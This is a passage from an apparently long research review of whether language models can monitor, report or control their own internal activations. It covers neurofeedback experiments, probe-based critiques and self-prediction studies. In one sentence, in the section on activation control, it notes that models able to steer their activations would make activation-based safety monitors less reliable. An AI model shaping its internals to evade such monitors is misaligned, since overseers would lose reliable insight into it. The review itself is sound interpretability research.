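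The other directions were principal components, which a researcher can compute without human labels. The first component is the direction along which the activations for different sentences vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on, with each component covering less of the variation than the one before. Li and colleagues used components from the 1st to the 512th. Since 600 sentences can define at most 599 components, the 512th is near the end and covers very little of the variation. Most components overlapped only slightly with the moral direction or not at all, so they had no obvious meaning.

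The researchers can use the moral direction to test whether a model is more accurate when the labels correspond to a familiar idea, and the components to test whether it is more accurate when activations vary more along the chosen direction.

### How well the models predicted the labels

Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as the prompt included more examples. Its accuracy on the moral direction rose quickly, then levelled off, and stayed higher than on any principal component. It still did substantially better than chance on the components, and better on early ones than on late ones. Accuracy on a given component also varied between layers. Overlap with the moral direction didn't explain this variation, so Li and colleagues suggest that other factors must matter.

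The high accuracy on the moral direction is hard to interpret because a model can judge the morality of a sentence by reading it. If the activation labels agree with human moral judgements for 90% of sentences, a model could score up to 90% by noticing that most sentences labelled 1 describe acceptable behaviour and then judging each new sentence as people would. This is less of a problem for labels from the components, because the examples have a less obvious theme. But a component with no obvious meaning might still correlate with something in the text, such as subject matter or tone.

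The effect of variance doesn't settle the matter either. The model might be able to recover a sentence's score on any direction, but always with a random error of about 1 unit. That error would rarely change a label if scores typically differed from the threshold by about 10 units, but it would change almost half of the labels if they typically differed by 0.1 units. With normally distributed scores and errors, and a threshold in the middle, the accuracy would be as follows.

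| Typical spread of the scores | Typical error | Labels predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 53% |

A model that read its own activations imperfectly would therefore do better on early components, as Llama did. But an outside program that estimated the activations from the text with errors of the same size would too, so Llama's better performance on early components isn't evidence for self-monitoring in particular.

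Labels computed from the last layer could provide a useful comparison. No layer comes after the last one, so the model cannot directly use the sentence's last-layer hidden states when it predicts the label. If its predictions for that layer are better than chance, it must be inferring the labels from lower layers or from the text. Li and colleagues report an average accuracy across all layers, so some of it may come from labels that the model could only infer indirectly.

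### The "metacognitive space"

Li and colleagues compared the language models with an ideal observer, a logistic regression with full access to a model's activations, to find out how much better a model could have done. Logistic regression should recover the labels well because it learns weights for the activations, and the labels come from a weighted sum of them. The ideal observer was much more accurate than the language models on the components tested. The researchers conclude that the activations contain the information but that models can report only part of it.

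Li and colleagues describe the directions that a model can report as approximately spanning a "metacognitively reportable space". Directions span a space when combining them can give any other direction in it, as north and east do on a map. The reportable space has far fewer dimensions than the full set of activations, and they conclude in the published abstract that models can monitor "only a small subset" of their activations.

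They don't say how many dimensions this space has. Their only estimate, between 32 and 128, is for the directions a model can control, not those it can report. To get it, they compared a model's effect on the component it was asked to change with its average effect on all the components. The effect on the requested component was larger for components up to the 32nd, but smaller for the 128th and 512th. They tested no components between the 32nd and the 128th, so the estimate is a range.

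The size of the reportable space is even less certain, because a model that performs worse than the ideal observer may be able to read its activations but not work out from the examples which direction the labels come from. This is a severe problem in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many directions will almost always fit every label in a set of a few hundred examples, just as two directions fitted sentences A and B. A learner can't choose between them from the examples alone, so it has to favour some kinds of direction over others.

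A learner that favoured directions with a familiar meaning or a large variance would learn the moral direction and the early components fastest. It would seem to have a small metacognitive space even if it could read every activation perfectly. The space may therefore reflect what a model can learn from a prompt rather than what it can monitor.

Li and colleagues note that a model could also learn the neurofeedback task through changes to its weights. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of labels from a late component would give it much more information about the direction. If it still couldn't predict the labels, that would more likely be because it can't read those activations. Success would be less informative, because fine-tuning might also teach the model to predict the labels from the words.

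Metacognition includes control as well as monitoring, so Li and colleagues also asked models to move their activations towards one of the two labels. The activations shifted as requested when a model wrote its own sentence, but much less when the sentence was fixed in advance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objects that the models could infer the target from the example sentences and continue the pattern. It proposes a stricter task, in which a model repeats one fixed sentence and sees only a score, so that the prompt alone doesn't reveal the target. If models can control their activations, safety tools that monitor activations will be less reliable.

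### What neurofeedback adds to ordinary in-context learning

Li and colleagues do not claim that their task reveals metacognitive abilities beyond those in standard in-context learning. They say that neurofeedback and in-context learning can be used to measure metacognition but are not definitions of it. They also say that words such as "metacognition" do not imply that the models are conscious or have human-like neural mechanisms.

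In their view, neurofeedback is more precise than an ordinary few-shot task, where it is unclear which part of a model's processing counts as doing the task and which as monitoring it. In the neurofeedback task, the researcher picks a specific first-order process, the model's activation along one direction, and tests how well the model can report it. Researchers could apply the same method to a single unit or a whole circuit. For instance, they could compute labels from the route that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to estimate a sum, and test whether the model could report that route even though it had described a different method in words.

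However, Li and colleagues also write that accurate prediction requires a model to monitor the activations behind the labels. The task's design doesn't establish this stronger claim. Given the weights, the prompt determines all the activations, so a model might predict the labels from features of the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a predictor can get the labels even from the first-layer input embeddings.

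Even if the model reads the activations behind the labels, this may not count as monitoring in the psychological sense. To label a new film review as "positive" or "negative", later layers have to use hidden states that earlier layers computed from the review's words, and some of these probably represent how favourable the review is. If a researcher computed the labels from those same hidden states, the model could solve the neurofeedback task with the same processing, even though the instructions would refer to the activation of its brain.

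One part of a model reading another part's activations can't be enough for metacognition, or every few-shot task would be metacognitive. To show more than that, an experiment would need evidence that the model distinguishes its own state from the properties of the text that the state represents. For example, the model might report that its activations represent an action as acceptable while correctly judging that the action is wrong.

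### Predicting which answer dominates

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used neurofeedback to test how well models could predict a property that is less visible in the text, the strength of two competing answers in their own processing.

Their interest came from a list of possible indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues published in 2023. One indicator, HOT-3, is that a system forms beliefs, acts on them, and tends to revise them based on metacognitive monitoring. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues emphasise that meeting this indicator would not prove that a model is conscious. They use "belief" to mean only a representation of a concept that forms inside the model in response to a prompt.

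A typical prompt is "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, Infiniti QX was manufactured by Fiat. Who manufactured Infiniti QX?" The true answer is Nissan, which the model gives when the prompt doesn't contradict it. The model writes out some reasoning and then a final answer, and the researchers measure how strongly "Nissan" and "Fiat" are present in its hidden states as it writes.

To do this, they use a method called Patchscopes, in which the model puts its own hidden states into words. They take a hidden state from the model's reasoning, run the model separately on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and replace the hidden state for "x" with the one they took. The model then continues the text. They repeat this with the replacement made at several layers, and if any of the resulting texts mentions Fiat, they count the original hidden state as containing "Fiat".

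They define an answer's belief dominance as the share of hidden states that contain it. Checking 10 tokens at 15 layers each gives 150 hidden states. If 60 contain "Fiat" and 30 contain "Nissan", the belief dominance is 60/150 = 0.40 for Fiat and 30/150 = 0.20 for Nissan. The true answer's score minus the false answer's score is −0.20, so Fiat, the false answer, dominates.

The researchers applied this measure to Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, mostly in the middle and upper layers, where the signal was clearest. The table gives the median difference for factual questions with various kinds of prompt. A positive number means the true answer dominated.

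| False answer in the prompt | Gemma | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentioned neutrally, as in "Ankara is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Stated as fact with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |

A neutral mention of the false answer had much less effect than a statement that it was true, so the measure doesn't just detect which words appear in the prompt. An encyclopedia as the source also strengthened the false answer more than a Reddit post did.

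Belief dominance was also related to the model's final answer. When the researchers added a hidden state containing the answer the model hadn't chosen, the balance between the two answers moved in the expected direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the answer. This is evidence that these representations influence what the model does. However, any shift in that direction counted as a success, even if the model still preferred its original answer.

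### Thirty examples and three levels

For the neurofeedback task, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the belief-dominance scores into three groups with k-means clustering, which groups nearby numbers. They labelled the groups 1 for low, 2 for middle and 3 for high. Each prompt contained 30 questions with their labels, ten from each group, followed by a new question. The model had to give only the label for the new question, and the prompt didn't explain what the labels meant. The researchers tested each model on at least 810 questions and repeated the test with five different sets of examples.

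They did this separately for the dominance of the true answer and of the false answer. They also used a second type of question, about what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", "it" could grammatically refer to the bee or the flower, but only the flower makes sense.

Guessing at random among three labels would be right 33% of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%. On pronoun questions, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time, while Llama's 34% to 35% was not significantly above chance. The researchers suggest that Llama did poorly on pronoun questions because its belief-dominance scores there were all close together.

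They also varied the number of groups for Llama on the factual questions.

| Number of labels | Chance | Dominance of the true answer | Dominance of the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 68% |
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 54% |
| 4 | 25% | 28% | 38% |

Llama could therefore often distinguish high scores from low ones, but with four labels it was only three points above chance for the true answer. Any ability it has to report these states is fairly coarse.

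Even the comparison with 33% may be too generous. The examples in the prompt were evenly divided between the three labels, but k-means doesn't produce groups of equal size, so the test questions may not have been. Before the intervention described below, Gemma rated the false answer's dominance as low 54% of the time, middle 29% and high 17%. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the questions were low and 20% were in each of the other groups. Gemma could then give the same mix of answers in random order and be right 0.54 × 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.20 + 0.17 × 0.20 = 42% of the time, which equals the bottom of its range on factual questions. Accuracy should therefore be compared with what each model's own mix of answers would achieve by chance.

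A model could also predict some of the labels from the wording of the questions, without monitoring its own activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that belief dominance depends on whether the prompt cites an encyclopedia or a Reddit post, although they describe the task as lacking obvious superficial patterns.

This version of the task also differs from the original in when the labelled activations occur. Li and colleagues computed labels from the hidden states for the sentences in the prompt. The belief-dominance labels come from hidden states recorded in an earlier run, while the model reasoned towards an answer. In the neurofeedback prompt, the model gives a label without writing that reasoning, so most of the states the label describes never occur. It has to predict how it would process the question, which is closer to forecasting its own behaviour than to monitoring its current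 state. Forecasting and monitoring may still be connected, since reading the question could already activate one of the answers.

### Changing the hidden states but not the text

To test whether the models relied on patterns in the text, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues changed the hidden states while keeping the prompt the same. They took a hidden state containing the false answer and added it to the model's hidden states for the new question, at every token after the mention of the false answer. They reasoned that a model using only superficial patterns would give the same labels as before, whereas a model monitoring its internal state would rate the false answer's dominance higher.

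On factual questions, the labels shifted as they expected.

| Label the model predicted | Low, before | Low, after | High, before | High, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, false answer's dominance | 54% | 20% | 17% | 47% |
| Gemma, true answer's dominance | 48% | 58% | 35% | 23% |
| Llama, false answer's dominance | 64% | 40% | 7% | 24% |
| Llama, true answer's dominance | 23% | 73% | 36% | 5% |

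Both models gave higher labels for the false answer and lower ones for the true answer. A general push towards higher or lower numbers wouldn't explain these opposite shifts. The results for pronoun questions were weaker. Gemma rated the implausible answer's dominance as high in 48% of cases, up from 17%, but it gave the plausible answer more high labels and more low ones. Llama's labels were mostly low before the intervention and remained so.

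The intervention shows that the models' labels depend on hidden states as well as on the exact words of the prompt, but this is true of any task a language model does, because it processes text only through its hidden states. If a model had learned to give a higher label whenever a question put more emphasis on the false answer, adding a hidden state for "Fiat" could have much the same effect as repeating the word "Fiat" in the question. The model would then be responding to a change in how it represents the question, which could be a purely first-order process.

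The percentages are also aggregates, so they don't show whether the new labels were accurate for individual questions. A stronger test would vary how much of the hidden state the researchers added, measure how far belief dominance changed when the model answered each question, and check whether its labels changed by a corresponding amount. It could also include a change to the wording that made the false answer equally dominant. If the model could report whether the hidden state or the wording had been changed, a response to the question's apparent content would no longer explain its answers.

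Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence of metacognitive monitoring. They leave open how the monitoring works and how a model might use it to revise its beliefs, although HOT-3 requires a disposition to revise beliefs this way. In their neurofeedback task, the model reports a label but doesn't have to act on it. To test whether a model uses the monitoring, researchers could have it label the false answer's dominance before answering the question, then check whether a high label makes it more likely to reconsider the claim in the prompt.

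## Whether the input alone explains the neurofeedback results

A model could predict neurofeedback labels by reading its own activations or by finding patterns in the sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, first released in May 2026, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel tested whether the patterns would be enough. They made the moral labels meaningless to see whether models could still learn them, and trained simple probes to predict other labels from the words alone.

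Singh and colleagues largely followed the procedure of Li and colleagues, using sentences from the same collection of moral and immoral acts. They used 900 sentences to find directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and kept another 600 for the prompts. Each run used 500 of those 600. The model saw up to 499 of them with labels and predicted the labels of the rest one at a time. They did 100 runs with the 8B model and 50 with the 70B model.

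### Labels from a meaningless direction

The moral direction comes from a logistic regression trained on human judgements. Singh and colleagues shuffled these judgements among the sentences before training it. After shuffling, "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" might count as a violation and "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" as acceptable. The regression still finds a direction, because a boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions can almost always separate 900 sentences, whatever their labels. But the direction no longer has a systematic connection to morality.

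They then used this direction to label new sentences. These labels depend on the model's activations just as much as the original ones did, so a model that knew the direction and could read its own activations would get them all right. The models' accuracy was well above chance on the original labels, but on the new ones it fell almost to the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the more common label. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models could have done well on the original labels without access to their hidden states, by learning from the examples that the labels were about morality.

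Li and colleagues had used late principal components for a similar purpose because these had no obvious meaning, and Llama 3.1 8B still did better than chance on them. Shuffling the labels avoids the assumption that late components are meaningless.

However, a model that read its activations imperfectly might also fail on the shuffled labels. Li and colleagues found that models were less accurate when activations varied little along a direction, and activations may well vary little along a direction fitted to random labels. Suppose activations have a typical spread of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. Neither axis is related to the shuffled labels, so the regression can only use chance differences between the two groups of sentences. To use both axes equally, it has to give the second a weight 100 times larger, because activations vary 100 times less along it. The resulting direction,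 scaled to length 1, points almost entirely along the second axis, and scores on it have a spread of only about 0.14. A model that read these scores with a typical error of 1 would get about 54% of the labels right.

This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither group tested it. Many regressions also penalise large weights, which would reduce the effect. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring how much activations vary along the shuffled direction and comparing the model's accuracy on that direction with its accuracy on a principal component of similar variance.

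Even an observer who could read every activation perfectly would need many examples to find an arbitrary direction. Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. Suppose these numbers varied equally and independently, and the observer estimated the direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the sentences labelled 0 from the average for those labelled 1. The observer's accuracy on new sentences would be as follows.

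| Labelled examples | Labels predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 54% |
| 500 | 59% |
| 4,096 | 71% |
| 40,960 | 88% |

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the true figures could be quite different. But poor accuracy after 499 examples may be weak evidence of what a model can read. After a reviewer raised a related concern, Singh and colleagues ran the test with more examples than the hidden state has dimensions. That many examples would not fit in Llama's context window, so they used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts very long prompts. This model still did well on the moral labels and poorly on the shuffled ones.

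The Qwen result makes a shortage of examples a less convincing explanation for the model's failure, though a language model may not learn efficiently from thousands of examples in a prompt. A useful control would be to train a logistic regression on the hidden states, using the same shuffled labels and the same number of examples as the model. If the regression learned the labels and the model did not, that would be better evidence that the model can't read those activations.

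The choice of baseline may also hide a weak ability. Singh and colleagues grouped the scores by clustering, which can produce unequal groups, whereas Li and colleagues split them at the median. Suppose a model has a weak internal signal that separates the two labels with a d′ of 0.5. With equal groups, its best possible accuracy is 60%, ten points better than guessing. If 70% of the sentences have the same label, its best possible accuracy is 70.4%, hardly better than the 70% it would get by always giving that label. The signal has an AUROC of 0.64 in both cases, so reporting AUROC would show whether the models had learned anything about the shuffled labels.

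### Predicting the labels from the words

For the principal components, Singh and colleagues kept the labels unchanged and tried to predict them from the input alone. They averaged each sentence's input embeddings, which they call layer 0, over its tokens and trained a linear probe on these averages to predict the labels computed from a later layer.

The average contains very little of what a language model normally computes about a sentence. At layer 0, a word has the same embedding regardless of the words around it, and averaging removes the order. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" therefore have the same average, so the probe gives the same output for both.

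Singh and colleagues trained the probes on 100, 200, 300 or 400 sentences and compared them with models that had seen the same number of examples in a prompt, averaging the results over the labels from every layer. For the first principal component, the probes matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B's own predictions. Singh and colleagues report similar results for other components. For Llama 3.1 70B, the labels from the first component were almost perfectly predictable from layer 0.

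This test weakens the original claim more than the shuffled labels do. A shortage of examples can't explain the result, because the probes had no more examples than the models did. Low variance can't explain it either, because activations vary most along the first component. If a weighted average of the words is enough to predict the labels, a model's success at predicting them is not evidence that it read its later activations.

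The model might still have read its own activations. Singh and colleagues claim only that the reported results don't require privileged access, and accept that some other version of the task might. To find out how the model made its predictions, researchers could compare its mistakes with the probe's. Suppose each is right about 80 of 100 sentences. They should mostly get the same 20 wrong if they rely on the same features of the text, but should both be wrong on only about four (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) if their mistakes are independent. If the model was right about most of the 20 sentences the probe got wrong, it would be using something the probe lacked, though this could be as ordinary as word order.

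The probe also has some access to the model itself, because the input embeddings are part of the model's weights. Training may have stored information in them that the plain text does not contain, such as how often the model encountered a word. A probe that used another model's embeddings, or simple word counts, would not have this access. It would probably also do well if the first component mainly reflects what the sentences are about, but Singh and colleagues' results do not establish that.

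### Predicting belief dominance from two names

Singh and colleagues also reanalysed the belief-dominance experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave them the data. The data covered 900 factual questions whose prompts asserted a false answer.

Belief dominance reflects a conflict inside the model between what it learned in training and what the prompt claims, so one might expect it to be hard to predict from the words. For a prompt claiming that Rome is the capital of France, Singh and colleagues gave one probe only the input embeddings for "France" and "Rome", and the other only those for "Paris" and "Rome". Neither pair of embeddings showed that the prompt contained a false claim, or whether the claim came from an encyclopedia or a Reddit post.

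They trained each probe on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 15 random splits. The table compares the probes with the models' in-context predictions of the three labels (low, middle and high). In the "natural" columns, the test questions have the labels in their original proportions. In the "balanced" columns, each label counts equally, so always giving the same label would be right 33% of the time.

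| Labels predicted | In context, natural | Two probes, natural | In context, balanced | Two probes, balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% and 55% | 45% | 53% and 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% and 48% | 41% | 50% and 48% |
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% and 49% | 47% | 49% and 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% and 57% | 39% | 51% and 54% |

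The probes were more accurate on average than the models in every comparison, though the gap for Llama and the true answer was too small to mean much. In each pair of figures, the first is for the probe given the question's subject and the false answer, and the second is for the probe given both answers.

As noted earlier, a model could score above 33% merely by favouring a common label, but the balanced results correct for this by counting each label equally. For Llama and the false answer, balancing lowered accuracy from 54% to 39%, so most of its apparent advantage over guessing came from the proportions of the labels. But all four in-context results remained above 33%, so the models had learned something about the labels.

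Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detected simple properties, such as how often a name occurs in text. A model's training text will include many statements that Paris is the capital of France, so a false claim is less likely to override what the model learned. The training text will contain much less about the musician Toko Yasuda, so a claim that she plays the piano rather than the guitar may override it more easily. A probe could use this difference if the embeddings of rare and common names differ consistently.

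If the models did the same, their predictions were like the quiz contestant's inference that regular players usually know their capitals, which an onlooker could make just as well. The models might instead have detected how strongly each question activated an answer, which would be closer to monitoring. Famous subjects tend to activate answers strongly, so the accuracy of their predictions doesn't show which the models relied on.

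This comparison is less even than the one for principal components, because the probes learned from about 450 labelled questions while the models had only 30 in their prompts. A probe trained on 30 questions might well do worse than the models. The names still contain enough information to predict the labels as well as the models did, but it's unclear how the models learned to use that information from so few examples. They might have learned during training which names are common, or they might have had some access to their own processing. Giving a second language model the same 30 questions and labels would help distinguish these explanations, because it would have similar general knowledge but no access to the first model's hidden states.

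When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added a hidden state for the false answer, the predicted labels shifted. Singh and colleagues think the names could explain this shift too, because the added state changes how the model represents those names.

### Why the input always contains the answer

In one sense, the input must explain the neurofeedback results. A model's weights are fixed, so the text in its prompt determines every hidden state, and the hidden states determine the labels. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could therefore work out every label from the text. This would be true of any label computed from hidden states, so it isn't enough by itself to show that the model lacks privileged access.

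Information theory makes this exact. Let X be the text, S the hidden state and Y the label. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y | X) is its entropy once the text is known. The mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), measures how much the text reveals about the label. S is a function of X, and Y is a function of S, which gives the following:

```
H(Y | X) = 0,   so  I(X; Y) = H(Y)
H(Y | S) = 0,   so  I(S; Y) = H(Y)

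I(S; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, S) = 0 − 0 = 0
```

With two equally common labels, H(Y) is 1 bit. The text and the hidden state each supply the whole bit. The last line gives the information that the hidden state adds beyond the text, which is always zero. If privileged access required this quantity to be positive, no label from an ordinary run of a model could qualify, however well the model predicted it. That would rule out even labels from the shuffled direction, which nobody has shown to be predictable from the words in practice.

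Singh and colleagues say that privileged access requires features of the hidden states that are "not recoverable from the input alone". Taken literally, this condition can be met only if something other than the text affects the hidden states, as when researchers alter them directly. Their experiments make more sense as tests of a weaker condition, that an outsider with limited knowledge or computation can't recover the labels.

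*In-Context Neurofeedback* defines strict privileged access as access to a quantity that the model has because its internal states encode it, but that an observer with only the model's input and output texts "cannot reliably recover". This observer doesn't have the weights, so the text no longer determines the label and I(S; Y | X) can be greater than zero. However, an observer who sees labelled examples can learn how labels relate to words, as the layer-0 probes did. Whether a label meets the definition therefore depends on how many examples the observer has and how well it learns from them.

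The other option is to limit what the outsider can compute. One can measure how much information a certain kind of predictor can extract from the text, rather than all the information the text contains. For two equally common labels, this is 1 bit minus the average uncertainty left by the best predictor of that kind. If a word-based probe assigns 80% probability to each answer it gives and is right 80% of the time, it extracts 0.28 bits. If a predictor that reads the hidden states assigns 95% probability and is right 95% of the time, it extracts 0.71 bits. The difference of 0.43 bits is information that was in the text but that the probe could not use.

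Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity can increase as a model processes a sentence. Given only the averaged words in the chasing example, a linear probe can only guess whether the dog did the chasing. The later layers of a capable model probably represent the answer in a form that a probe could easily read. So this version of privileged access is possible, and it fits the usual definition, which only requires that an outsider could not get the information as easily or as reliably.

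Singh and colleagues' results still count against the original claim under this weaker condition. For the first principal component, a very simple predictor did about as well as the model did in context, so there was no advantage to explain. But beating that predictor would not establish privileged access either. A linear probe on averaged words captures little of what a sentence means, so a model might beat it just by understanding the sentences. A second language model that read the same prompt would be harder to beat, and a perfect copy of the first model would be impossible to beat. The result of any such test therefore depends on which predictor researchers choose for the comparison.

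### Removing the clues from the control task

In the experiments where models shifted their activations on request, the models may only have controlled what they wrote. *In-Context Neurofeedback* raised this doubt, and Singh and colleagues share it.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* proposed a stricter task, in which four Llama and Qwen models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each. In one condition, the score rewarded activations that a probe read as positive in sentiment; in another, it rewarded negative ones; and in a third, it was random. For activations from the middle layer, the probe's reading became more positive over the turns in all three conditions, so most of the change can't have been a response to what the score rewarded. Across three datasets, some settings showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

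In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) used scores designed to be hard to guess from the text. Some models raised or lowered their own scores considerably by writing new sentences, but no more than another model of similar competence could by writing sentences for them. When the sentence was fixed, three of ten models still shifted their scores slightly in the requested direction.

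Neither experiment asked models to predict labels, so neither directly repeats the tests by Li and colleagues. The small effects with a fixed sentence can't come from choosing different words, which makes them better evidence of some control over activations than the earlier results. But the outside writers succeeded, and Baldelli and colleagues conclude that a writer can learn from the scores which sentences change them, even when the connection between the text and the score is not obvious. In a prediction task, a label that seems unrelated to the text may therefore still be learnable from it.

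### Labels that would separate the explanations

A model might read its activations with some error, or it might rely only on simple patterns in the text. The existing tests mostly use directions for which both explanations lead to the same result. The table shows the expected results under each explanation, assuming the model has enough examples to learn the labels.

| Direction behind the labels | Model reads its activations | Model uses simple text patterns |
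| --- | --- | --- |
| High variance, easy to predict from the words | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Low variance, hard to predict from the words | Fails | Fails |
| High variance, hard to predict from the words | Succeeds | Fails |
| Low variance, easy to predict from the words | Fails | Succeeds |

The first principal component belongs in the top row. The shuffled direction may belong in the second row, if its variance is as low as the earlier example suggests. Only the kinds of labels in the last two rows would distinguish between the explanations.

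To find a direction with high variance that is hard to predict from the words, a researcher could train a strong text-only predictor to estimate a model's hidden states for many sentences. They could then subtract its estimates from the real hidden states and look for directions along which the remainder varies a lot. Baldelli and colleagues chose some of their directions in a similar way, from the part of the activations that a separate sentence encoder could not reconstruct.

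The next step would be to label new sentences by their scores along such a direction and check the labels in two ways. Text-only predictors should do no better than chance, even those trained on far more examples than the prompt contains. A logistic regression on the hidden states should do well with only as many examples as the prompt contains, since otherwise the model could not reasonably be expected to learn the labels. Both checks should use balanced labels, so that a weak ability would show up as accuracy above 50%.

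The researcher would then give the prompt to the model and to a second language model of similar ability. Suppose the first model gets 70% of the labels right, the second model gets 52%, the text-only predictors get 50%, and the regression on the hidden states gets 85%. Neither simple word patterns nor ordinary reading would easily explain the first model's success. But if the second model had also got 70%, the labels would depend on something any capable reader could work out, and the text-only predictors would have been too weak to detect it.

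A score near 50% for the first model would be clearer evidence against access than its failure on the shuffled labels, because neither low variance nor a shortage of information in the examples could explain it. The model might still fail because a bias towards directions with a familiar meaning excludes the right one. Fine-tuning on more labels could overcome this bias, but Singh and colleagues avoid fine-tuned models because the training may create a mechanism for the task instead of revealing an existing ability.

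Singh and colleagues would not count success as introspection either, because they also require second-order computation, which they compare to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every transformer uses its hidden states the way an ordinary program uses its values, and a model that got 70% of the labels right might be doing only that. It could have information that the outsiders lacked without representing that information as being about its own processing.

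## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

Another language model is a much stronger outside observer than a probe on averaged words, because it can understand the same questions as the model being studied. Researchers can give both models the same information and ask each to predict how the studied model will behave, or whether its answer will be right. If the studied model has privileged access to its own processing, it should predict itself better than the other model can.

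Testing whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can is stricter than testing whether its self-predictions are accurate. A model might correctly predict most of its failures using only the fact that language models are bad at long multiplication, and a second model could use that fact to make the same predictions.

A single comparison can still mislead, because one model may be better at prediction in general or easier to predict. Each model should therefore predict both itself and the other. Suppose model A is ten points better than model B at predicting any model. This adds ten points both to A's score for predicting itself and to its score for predicting B. Subtracting the average score for predicting the other model from the average score for self-prediction cancels this difference, along with any difference in how predictable the two models are, and leaves the self-advantage.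 The two models also need equivalent training, since a model that has seen thousands of A's answers will probably predict A better than one that has seen none.

### Training models to predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this design with fine-tuned models. In one example, the researchers asked for the second character of the response a model would give if prompted to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would answer "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They also asked whether a model would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers recorded their actual behaviour in separate runs.

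Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to predict their own behaviour, and trained other copies of each to predict the other model's behaviour. Each self-trained model and its cross-trained counterpart learned from 30,000 examples each, in the same mix. The table gives their accuracy on sets of prompts not used in training.

| Behaviour to predict | Llama's predictions | GPT-4o's predictions |
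| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

On average, the models predicted their own behavior about 15 percentage points more accurately (48.5% and 49.4%) than they predicted each other's (31.8% and 36.6%). A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The model's predictions also shifted when its behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The second round of training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour, so the model can't have been relying only on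 a memorised description of how it used to behave.

Before training, however, GPT-4o's accuracy was only 32.6%, close to what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Even after training, the models couldn't beat that baseline on longer responses, when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

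Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out their answer internally and then finding its second character. This would explain the failures on long responses, which a model can't work out in a single pass through its layers. But it would also make the result less like metacognition. Someone asked for the second letter of Australia's capital thinks of "Canberra" and says "a", without monitoring how the name came to mind. *Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that the experiments may not distinguish introspection on hidden states from simulation of the model's ordinary response. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model predicts itself better than other models do, and attributes this to its access to its own learned abstractions. On that view, the results don't demonstrate that models are aware of their own processing.

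The advantage does not always appear. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B either on claims about their own behaviour or on claims about each other's. The models trained on each other's behaviour did as well as those trained on their own. Both models are much smaller than Llama 70B, so they may lack an ability that larger models can learn.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

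In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to correctness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. In the first version, the predictor saw the question but not the answer.

| Model answering | Model predicting | Accuracy | AUROC |
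| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 |

The accuracies show no self-advantage, but they are poor evidence against one. Qwen answers about 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama about 78.3%, so always predicting "right" would score about as well as these predictors did. AUROC is more informative and shows a self-advantage of about 0.01, but with roughly 3,500 test questions, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

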